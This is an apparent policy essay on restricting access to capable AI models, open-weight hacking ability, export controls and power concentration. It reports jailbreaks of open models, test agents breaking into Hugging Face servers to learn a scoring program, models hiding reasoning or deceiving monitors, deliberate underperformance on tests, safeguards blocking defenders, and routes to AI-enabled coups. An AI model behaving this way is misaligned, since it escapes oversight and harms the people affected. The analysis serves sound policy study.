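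That training has provided little protection. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking a few more times. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not block exploit writing or attacks. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed" because they blocked some requests but allowed the model to help develop exploits.

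A user can also alter the weights of an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 and found that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. Peter Garraghan, founder of the testing company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such an altered version. Mindgard's more elaborate jailbreak of the older Kimi 2.6 took a week.

Criminals find these methods quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Refusal training therefore adds days or weeks to the lag, and probably adds nothing against a skilled attacker.

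Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. This temporary restriction gives at least some defenders a head start, but many repairs take longer than two weeks.

### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

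The table compares the lag with the time defences take. Xiao and colleagues describe the pace of the first four. The encryption dates are US government targets.

| Defence | Usual time | Done in four months? | Done in seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a Firefox fix that is already written | A median of 19 days | Yes | Yes |
| Update a well-managed group of Windows computers | 7 to 11 days | Yes | Yes |
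| Repair other business software | Many weeks or months | Sometimes | Usually |
| Update medical devices and industrial controls | At fixed maintenance times, if the maker allows it | Often not | Sometimes |
| Rewrite important software in a safer programming language | Probably years | No | No |
| Replace the US government's encryption | Deadlines from 2030 to 2035 | No | No |

A repair often has to pass through several organisations, and their delays add up. Suppose Larkfield gives its model to a maker of hospital software on 1 January. The maker takes 30 days to find the worst flaws and 45 days to write and test repairs, so it releases an update on 17 March. A hospital that installs updates weekly has the repairs by 24 March. One that installs them every three months may have to wait until 15 June.

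If criminals get an equally good model after four months, on 1 May, the slower hospital is exposed for up to 45 days. If they get it after seven months, both hospitals are ready. The extra three months wouldn't help a hospital whose scanner can't take updates.

Software remains at risk after defenders repair old flaws, because attackers can study each new fix to learn where to look. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the public changes to Firefox's code that users had not yet received. The model built attacks on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours and roughly $1,000 for each. An attacker could read files on a victim's computer once the victim visited a web page, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of work, so the result doesn't apply to every browser.

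Once attackers have such a model, software companies need to get fixes to users within hours of making the code public. Mozilla had already moved Firefox's small updates from roughly monthly to weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than a week.

### What early access achieved

Mozilla is the best-documented case of a defender using its head start. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But not all of AI's help to Mozilla came from restricted access. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6, an older and publicly available model, had already found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious.

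We can't tell from the 423 bug fixes how many attacks they prevented, because some of the bugs may have been useless to criminals and others might have stayed hidden for years. Epoch AI's test is better evidence of what remained. Each of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied partly on a flaw that nobody had made public, so Mozilla had not removed every flaw that a downloadable model could find. Mozilla fixed this one on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

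Unlike most organisations, Mozilla also has staff who can judge hundreds of bug reports and a browser that updates itself. The software developer jyn argues that advanced models have made finding and fixing flaws fast, and that getting the repairs to everyone is now the hard part. So there is strong evidence that a few capable software makers use the time, but only weak evidence that the organisations that depend on their software do.

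### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were taking a hacking test. METR, the independent evaluator, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

Hugging Face's defenders wanted to analyze the attackers' code. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked this, so the defenders used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. One was GLM-5.2, which had been public for less than four weeks.

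Restricting public access couldn't have prevented this attack, because the agents belonged to the developer and ran on its behalf. The filters also failed to stop the agents, and they hindered the victim. The victim was better off because it had access to a model published by a Chinese company, which the proposed restrictions would have made unavailable.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

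Papadatos has the stronger argument about hospitals. Hugging Face's staff work with open-weight models every day and could set one up in an emergency. A hospital with two security workers probably couldn't, and the gang attacking it would have had weeks to prepare.

But the case is strong evidence against filters that make no exception for defenders. Hugging Face would not have needed GLM-5.2 if it had already been approved to use a closed model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's programme for such users didn't open until October, and a defender has to apply before an attack begins.

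### What the public gives up

Later in July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that they make advanced AI more accessible, increase transparency and let outsiders find and repair flaws in the models. They also said defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Z.ai makes a similar case against Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools too.

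Anthropic did not sign. Days later, Amodei published a reply disputing that open weights help people develop safeguards. CBS News reports that he thought it "at least as likely" that they would make that work harder.

Each side is right about a different stage of fixing a safeguard. Open weights let researchers examine a model's internal workings, which helps them discover why a safeguard fails. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its own safety research, even though it warns about their dangers. But a closed model is easier to repair, because the developer can fix it once for every user. If Z.ai publishes a safer version of GLM-5.3, attackers can keep using the old one.

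Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to organisations that want to run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls.

AISI also lists other benefits of open-weight models that users of closed services lose. Users can run an open-weight model without sending private data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and keep using it indefinitely because nobody can alter or withdraw their copy. It may also be cheaper: AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched.

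Whether these losses outweigh the harm prevented depends heavily on who still gets access. Suppose that publishing Larkfield's model would enable 100 serious attacks over six months, but would also help small organisations stop 60 attacks that would otherwise succeed. Restricting the model to Larkfield's own staff would then result in 40 fewer attacks than publishing it. If Larkfield also gave vetted access to enough small organisations to stop 30 of the 60, there would be 70 fewer. If publication would enable only 50 attacks, restricting the model to staff would result in ten more attacks than publishing it, while the same vetted access would still result in 20 fewer.

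The example assumes that vetting keeps out every attacker, and it ignores the model's uses other than hacking and defence. The public would lose much more if the withheld model helped doctors find treatments. The letter's arguments are strongest against a general ban on open weights, because most open-weight models add little to what attackers already have. They are much weaker against delaying release by some months for the few models that add a lot.

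### Resilience or time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting capable models to a few organisations. They say this approach, called nonproliferation, is hard to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and makes society fragile by leaving it dependent on a few companies. They favour resilience, meaning measures that prevent or limit harm no matter who has the technology.

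One example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model can't reliably block this use, because the same request for a persuasive email could come from a criminal or a marketing department. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the attack later, whether a restricted model, an open-weight model or a person wrote the email. They also keep working after a restriction on access ends.

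However, restricting access can provide some of the time needed to build resilience. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that dangerous abilities will eventually spread. She calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

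This view fits the evidence on hacking better than either permanent restriction or immediate release. Four to seven months was enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws, but nobody has a realistic way to make a restriction last for decades. It is still unclear whether developers should deliberately lengthen the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor would worry about the power this gives the few who have access during that time. Lengthening it helps most when an essential defence is nearly ready, as with the slower hospital, which needed 45 more days.

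Some defences take so long to build that work on them has to start before the danger appears. If a defence takes two years and the lag is four to seven months, work must begin 17 to 20 months before the first model with the dangerous ability exists. Governments would therefore have to act on forecasts, and would sometimes pay for defences against abilities that arrived late or never.

A long delay in public access is more valuable for biological abilities than for most hacking ones, because biological defenses take longer to put in place. A software company can repair a flaw on millions of machines with one update, but vaccines have to be tested and manufactured, and people have to agree to take them. Better air filters, stocks of masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would also help, but they too take longer than a software update.

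### What export controls can and can't do

The US government showed in June 2026 that export controls can quickly cut off access to a closed model. Its order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, neither the company nor the government could have recalled the copies.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The weights themselves are a poor target, because files are easy to copy and a Chinese company that publishes its own model doesn't need an American licence. Computing hardware is more promising, because chips can't be downloaded. A government could restrict sales of advanced chips, or require companies that rent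 out computers to check who their customers are.

Hardware controls mainly affect people who need a lot of computing. A shortage of chips would affect a state that wants to run 100,000 copies of a model as researchers, but probably not a criminal who wants one Firefox exploit. If controls made computing ten times as expensive, the $1,000 exploit would cost $10,000, and a ransomware gang could still make a profit.

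A government can also act before publication by forbidding its own developers to release certain weights. If only one country does this, it might do more harm than good. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing models as capable as GLM-5.3, attackers would use GLM-5.3, and American defenders who wanted an open-weight model would have to use it too and trust that its Chinese developer had not tampered with it. The rule would help more if the withheld American models were well ahead of any that people could download, or if China adopted a similar rule.

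American policy has mostly dealt with closed models. According to The Next Web, the voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' hacking risks reportedly did not cover open models as of August.

### Would a superintelligent system change the answer?

A superintelligent system would presumably help attackers far more than Mythos Preview does, so the first premise would be easier to accept. The harm might also be permanent, and resilience depends on surviving the first failures. A hospital can restore its records after a ransomware attack, and software makers learn from each incident, but nobody could learn from a misuse that killed most people or put one group in control for good. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will develop this way, and warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do serious damage if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

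The time gained by restricting access could grow or shrink. Rivals may fall years behind if AI speeds up research only at the leading company, but they may stay within months of it if they can steal its methods or train on its model's answers. A six-month lag would help little if the defences had to be perfect by the end of it.

Defenders might need less time, since they could use the system themselves. The system might rewrite a country's most important software in weeks, but it couldn't vaccinate people or replace old medical equipment that quickly. The public would also be installing software written by a system that few people could check for tampering.

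The number of holders matters more when a single misuse can cause irreversible harm. Suppose each holder of a superintelligent system independently has a 0.1% chance a year of causing such harm. With 1,000 holders, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With one holder, the chance is 0.1%, assuming that being the only holder doesn't make it more likely to cause such harm.

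That condition is doubtful. Rivals, regulators and critics restrain a holder partly because they have comparable tools or can see what the holder is doing. If removing that restraint raised the chance from 0.1% to 5% a year, one unchecked holder would be about as dangerous as 51 holders who could check one another (1 − 0.999⁵¹ ≈ 0.05). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much people's behaviour would change once no one could stop them.

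## How restricted access can concentrate power

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. The power it gives them depends on how few they are and how far their system surpasses the best one available to anyone else. If Larkfield let five executives use a model slightly better than its public one, they would gain little, but with a model years ahead, they might outwit the institutions meant to restrain them.

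A developer can protect its weights without creating exclusive access, at least below SL5. Exclusive access also differs from keeping a system's abilities secret. For example, a president could openly reserve a system for himself and publish its test scores.

### The coup argument

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a state, including an established democracy. The argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which were far beyond the AI of April 2025, when the paper came out. It depends on four premises:

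1. AI systems can replace the soldiers, officials and experts whose refusal now limits what a leader can do.
2. Only a few people control those systems.
3. Nobody else has systems that can match them.
4. Outsiders don't find out in time to intervene.

A plotter may not need all four, depending on the route to power. Planting hidden loyalties in military systems is another route, which the table leaves out.

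| Route | Must the armed forces already use autonomous AI? | Must the plotter be ahead of rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Command military AI systems that obey one leader | Yes | No |
| Hack the armed forces' AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Build a private force in secret | No | Yes |
| Use AI advice to plan an ordinary coup or dismantle checks on a leader's power | No | Not always, but a lead helps |

A head of state whose army already consisted of obedient machines could seize power even if rivals had equally good AI and everyone was watching. A company executive with no army would need all four premises to hold to do the same.

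### Would machines obey where people refuse?

Even a dictator needs many soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter could get around this without replacing the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

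Engineers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders. A machine that did so reliably might be a better safeguard than a soldier, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But it is hard to specify which orders the machine should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may each claim to be acting legally, and a president with excellent AI lawyers could produce a plausible justification for every order. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law.

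The need for physical force is a better objection for now, because AI systems can't occupy a parliament, however many copies are running or however well they plan. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 as production grows, but concedes that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at all physical tasks. Until armies rely on autonomous weapons, a plotter can't take over a military force by hacking it. They would need human soldiers or a hidden force of their own.

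A company that supplies an AI system can also limit how a government uses it, but the government can punish the company and look for a more willing supplier. From June 2024, Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that an official later found the contract's limits too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. Anthropic conceded some points but kept those two restrictions. The department then dropped the company as a contractor and designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label that Mounk said the government usually reserves for companies such as Huawei.

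### How few people could control the systems?

So far, AI companies have let employees use their best models with few safeguards and released more restricted versions to the public some months later. Forethought expects companies to limit who may use their models as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand an exemption because the limits slow him down, and a head of state could demand one in the name of national security. Once AI systems do the research, a company also has less reason to give human researchers access.

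An ordinary security measure can quickly reduce the number of people with access. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Ball estimates in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half the research staff at leading developers. A similar order could therefore shut out up to half of a leading developer's researchers in a day.

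The officials and companies that impose such restrictions may not want to seize power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls recent American moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and notes that officials often reverse part of them. But he thinks some part usually remains, so control over information and power gradually tightens.

Companies also have a commercial reason to share their AI. Larkfield can make money by selling access to its best model, and Ball argues that winning the AI race requires the best AI to spread rapidly through the economy. But Larkfield could also profit by selling a weaker model, or by using its best one to design drugs and selling those. The profit motive therefore makes it likely that the public will have capable AI, though not necessarily the most capable AI.

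### Could rivals keep up?

Rival developers are the main obstacle to anyone trying to seize power with superior AI, because others could use equally good systems to repair software, expose propaganda and plan a defence. In April 2025, Forethought noted that only three companies had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. It expected the number of leading projects to fall as costs rose or governments merged projects.

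So far, the leading AI developers remain close in capability. Amodei has said that the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months.

A short lead could become much more valuable if AI sped up AI research. Suppose Larkfield's research becomes ten times as fast, and its rival reaches the same point four months later. By then, Larkfield has made 40 months of ordinary progress. If both companies continue at the faster speed, the rival's four-month delay keeps it more than three years of ordinary progress behind. At 1.9 times the earlier speed, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a four-month lead would equal only about 7.6 months of ordinary progress.

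The calculation assumes that research doesn't slow down again. If Larkfield ran out of chips or useful ideas, the rival would catch up. Even a 40-month advantage might not be enough for a coup if Larkfield had only four months to use it. Larkfield might finish a hacking campaign in that time, but building factories and an army of drones would probably take longer.

A shortage of chips would also limit how many copies of a model Larkfield could run. Forethought estimates that a company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030 if each needed only as much computing power as a human brain. If each copy needed a thousand times more, the company could still run one to ten million. For comparison, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had 130,000 workers at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A chip shortage would have to reduce the number of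 copies much further to remove the advantage altogether.

Competition between developers does little to restrain someone who can command all of them. If the US government took control of the best system at every American company, the president would face no domestic rival with comparable AI, even if the companies had been closely matched.

### Would outsiders notice?

Building a private army now takes many people a long time, and any of them might report it. Suppose each person who learned of a plot had an independent 10% chance of reporting it. With 50 people involved, the chance of at least one report would be over 99% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If obedient machines replaced all but five of them, the chance would fall to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

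Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing a secret army than of noticing the AI system that planned it. The army would still need factories, materials and electricity, which satellites and suppliers can reveal. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it runs an ordinary model or a superintelligent one. Forethought adds that leaders could hide a secretly loyal model's abilities by having it deliberately do badly on tests.

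The American government's AI testers are badly placed to warn the public. Their agency, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said that the White House had recently become involved and that the agency's officials were now asked to report informally to one of its offices. If a president is the person who might misuse AI, an agency that answers to the president's staff can't provide an independent check, though some people think the White House's involvement could bring the agency more influence and money.

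As of mid-October, the administration had also not published the White House framework for reviewing new models. It was still unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

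### How power could concentrate without a coup

A small group could also gain control gradually, without breaking the law or ordering anyone to seize power. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, argues that governments now benefit when citizens are healthy and productive, because citizens do the work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and a few AI companies provided most of the revenue, a government would have less to gain from serving everyone else. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on revenue from oil or minerals become less accountable to their people.

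Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could replace the strikers with machines. Elections would continue but might come too rarely to matter. If AI made technical progress ten times as fast, 40 years of progress at the earlier pace would fit into a four-year term, and voters could no longer undo the effects of the decisions they were judging.

Courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings, so a government whose AI systems obeyed only its leader could ignore a judge more easily. It could also abuse powers it already has. Most governments lack the staff to enforce every law against everyone, but a leader could use cheap AI to examine every opponent's taxes and business dealings while leaving his supporters alone, and each investigation might be legal.

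In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a council of officials and company executives takes charge of American AI. The companies' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, assess the options and select which information reaches its members. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control of the council, but they don't need to because it already makes the decisions they want.

Automation alone wouldn't produce this outcome. Retired people don't strike and often pay little income tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. Citizens would lose their influence only if elections also stopped working, for example because voters couldn't find out what was happening. 80,000 Hours also describes forces that could keep power spread out. Competition might give consumers better and better models, more companies might enter the market if leading systems become cheaper to build, and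 AI might make it easier for citizens to vote directly on policies.

Exclusive access makes the gradual path more dangerous because the public has to rely on weaker advisers than the people in charge. Wider access would reduce that disadvantage but wouldn't restore the value of people's labour. If everyone could use Larkfield's model, the owners of the chips and data centres might still collect most of the income.

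### Models kept inside the company

In late 2026, the strongest argument for exclusive access came from people worried about safety. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models far more capable than anything public, though still short of outperforming people in virtually every field. As an example, Mills cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved mathematical problem, which an Anthropic mathematician presented after using an unreleased version of Claude.

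In tests, the models were difficult and sometimes impossible to control. Some hid their reasoning or gave false explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies and outside researchers also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. The report is good evidence that the debate was happening but weaker evidence of how many employees took each side. Neither company denied that the debate was happening in its quoted reply, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that might slow its releases.

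Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. This is a good argument against the idea that internal use solves the control problem. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a company's test. A model that deceives its monitors could also do more damage while working on the company's own code than as a chatbot with few permissions.

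One compromise would let outsiders use the models only through limited products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use would still carry risks. Under this compromise, only a few employees and executives could apply the full model to any task they chose. A company could end up with this exclusive access even if its only motive was safety.

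Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover models that a developer uses internally and never releases. Such rules might also encourage this practice, since a developer could avoid them by releasing nothing. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, calls for safeguards that also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

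In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research warned that a developer could automate its research out of public view, then lose control of its systems or gain power that nobody outside could check. The same year, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against training a human-level system in secret. He thought secrecy would leave a small group to judge whether the system was safe, without the many outside researchers who might catch the group's mistakes, and would let that group choose the system's goals before anyone else could object.

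A developer could tell a legislature about such a system and let independent safety researchers examine it in private, even if announcing it would alert thieves and push rivals to hurry.

### Three thieves or one leader?

Suppose Larkfield builds a superintelligent system and its government takes control of the system. In one outcome, three rival states steal the weights, so four governments have the system. In the other, nobody steals the weights, but only one leader may use the system. Which outcome is worse depends on several assumptions.

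| Assumption | Outcome it makes worse | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The system can design weapons that nobody can defend against | Theft | More governments could use such weapons or lose control of them |
| The thieves are dictatorships | Theft | Rulers who face few checks gain better tools for surveillance and repression |
| The leader can ignore courts and elections | Sole control | Nobody at home can stop him |
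| An early lead keeps growing | Sole control | Other countries never become able to resist him |
| The system has harmful goals that nobody has noticed | Either | Theft gives it more places to act, while sole control leaves fewer people to find the fault |

Suppose each government that has the system has an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe with it. If four governments have it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). If only one has it, the chance is 5%, but its leader might also become a permanent dictator. If a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as a catastrophe, sole control is worse once the chance of dictatorship exceeds about 14%. If theft started a race that raised each of the four governments' chance of causing a catastrophe to 8%, that threshold would rise to about 25%.

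These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out the chance that theft helps the three thieves become permanent dictators at home. It does show that how much someone fears dictatorship or trusts the leader doesn't by itself determine whether they will think theft or dictatorship is the worse risk.

### Does theft check monopoly?

If wide access lets people restrain one another, as Forethought argues, then theft might sometimes make the world safer by ending a monopoly. Forethought doesn't draw that conclusion, and it recommends strong security, including against senior executives. Theodore Hall, a young physicist on the Manhattan Project who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, later gave a similar reason for doing so, saying he had feared an American monopoly.

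Theft of the AI system could restrain Larkfield's government abroad. If the government planned to disable another country's defences, that country could use a stolen copy to find and repair the weaknesses first. This restraint might not last, because the monopoly would return if Larkfield's next models improved quickly and the thieves lacked the methods to keep up.

Theft by states would help ordinary citizens much less. In all four countries, only the leaders would have the system, so there would be four monopolies instead of one. A dictator who stole the weights might become harder to overthrow. Getting the atomic bomb, for example, did not weaken Stalin's government.

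A theft could also make every government less careful. A developer with a nine-month lead can use some of it for testing, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, but has little time to spare if a theft erases that lead. Even someone who fears monopoly most therefore has strong reasons not to rely on theft as a check.

Open models can provide some of the benefits of wider access without theft. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that they can be critical to preventing top-down control of AI. Citizens as well as governments can use published models, but so can criminals, and the models are only a partial check on concentrated power if they are much weaker than the leading system.

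Leaking information is also very different from leaking weights. If an employee told a parliament that one man had locked everyone else out of Larkfield's system, the parliament would have a reason to act, but no foreign state would get a copy of the weights.

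## Who should hold the strongest systems

A parliament that learns one man controls Larkfield's system can act only if somebody has the power to stop him. The main proposals for who should hold such a system differ in who would have that power, who could use the system, and how well they would prevent theft.

| Proposed holder | How well does it stop theft? | Who can use the system? | Who can stop the holder? |
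|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Well, if it reaches SL5 | Officials and vetted staff | Courts and the legislature, if they find out in time |
| Several companies under strict security | Less well, since a thief can pick the weakest | Company staff, and customers where security allows | The government and, to some extent, rival companies |
| An international body | Unclear, with one site to guard but staff from many countries | Whoever the member states agree on | The member states, unless the host country seizes the site |
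| Rival states that deter one another | Well against terrorists, less well against each other | Each state's developers, up to a limit | Rival states, through sabotage |
| Nobody | Completely, if every country complies | Nobody | Whoever enforces the ban |

### One national project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of US government project to build superintelligence would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected a partnership like the one between the Defense Department and companies such as Boeing, with a few hundred core researchers working in a secure facility.

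Aschenbrenner's best argument is that only a state can protect the strongest AI systems from other states. A government can vet staff, share intelligence and provide equipment that companies can't buy. He also thought that a government with courts, elections and a chain of command was a safer holder than a chief executive who answers to almost nobody.

The main objection to a national project is that it would give the executive branch exclusive access to the strongest systems, which could weaken the courts and elections that the case for the project relies on. Giving judges and legislators access too could avoid some of this, but secrecy rules and a president's wishes would both make that harder.

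### Several companies under strict security

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It leans against a merger because one project would concentrate too much power. Rival companies can expose one another's failures, and customers or officials who distrust one company can use another's model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

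The main objection is that several companies are harder to protect than one project and more likely to race. In the earlier example of four developers, each with a 10% risk of theft a year, the chance that at least one loses its weights in a year is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). A merged project would be safer from theft unless its own annual risk exceeded 34%. Forethought was unsure which arrangement would be more secure, because a single project could spend more on defence but might also provoke stronger attacks sooner.

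Competition also does little to restrain a government that can command every company. If all four companies worked at SL5, four small groups would have access instead of one, and the public would still be using weaker models.

### An international body

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a single international institution for developing advanced AI and a halt to such work everywhere else. If the consortium worked, no country could use the system to dominate the others, and its members would have less reason to race or steal.

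Rival states sharing control of a system would have to agree on who may use it and trust one another not to build others in secret. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of the most dangerous atomic activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. AI could be harder to control than atomic technology, because the results of years of work fit into a file.

The voting rule would also be a problem. Giving every member a veto would let one government block a use that would save lives, while under majority rule the minority might fear that the others would use the system against them. Under any rule, the country hosting the computers could send in its army to seize them. Members could make a seizure less useful by splitting the keys needed to run the system among several countries, but the host might still obtain the weights while a chip was using them.

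### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, assume that a state will try to stop a rival from building a system that could dominate it. The threatened state can spy on the project, damage its training runs with covert cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They combine it with nonproliferation, which would keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

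Unlike a treaty, deterrence can work between governments that don't trust each other. It also gives a state a reason not to start a crash programme, since its rivals would probably notice the construction and attack before the system was ready.

The main objection is that a state may misjudge how close its rival is. Satellite images don't show a new training method, and an ordinary data centre may look like a threat. If mistaken fears had a 5% chance each year of causing a serious attack, the chance of at least one attack within ten years would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

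Deterrence also conflicts with SL5, which aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. If each side's data centres could keep out the other's hackers, a frightened government would have to accept the rival's project or bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy therefore needs defences that stop terrorists but leave each great power able to interfere with the other. Developers probably could not build such selective defences, and probably would not want to. Even successful deterrence restrains a leader only abroad, so it does little to protect citizens from their own leader.

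### No holder at all

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent systems, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. The bills would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules.

Sanders argues for a ban on artificial superintelligence because of concentrated power as well as accidents. In his Senate office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said the future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". If nobody builds such a system, nobody can steal it, tamper with it or reserve it for a president. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and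 Google DeepMind.

The House bill generally applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the department's head would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a halt, sets its training limit at 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips would reach in about three days. Without annual adjustments, improvements in training methods would eventually let developers train much more capable models without breaking the law.

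Developers couldn't modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause either. Without an exception for security, this could stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw.

The definition of superintelligence is also disputable. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The Standard describes the bill as requiring a system to surpass people in most fields. The "match or exceed" wording might cover a model that is only as good as a competent professional, and a company could spend years in court over whether its model qualified.

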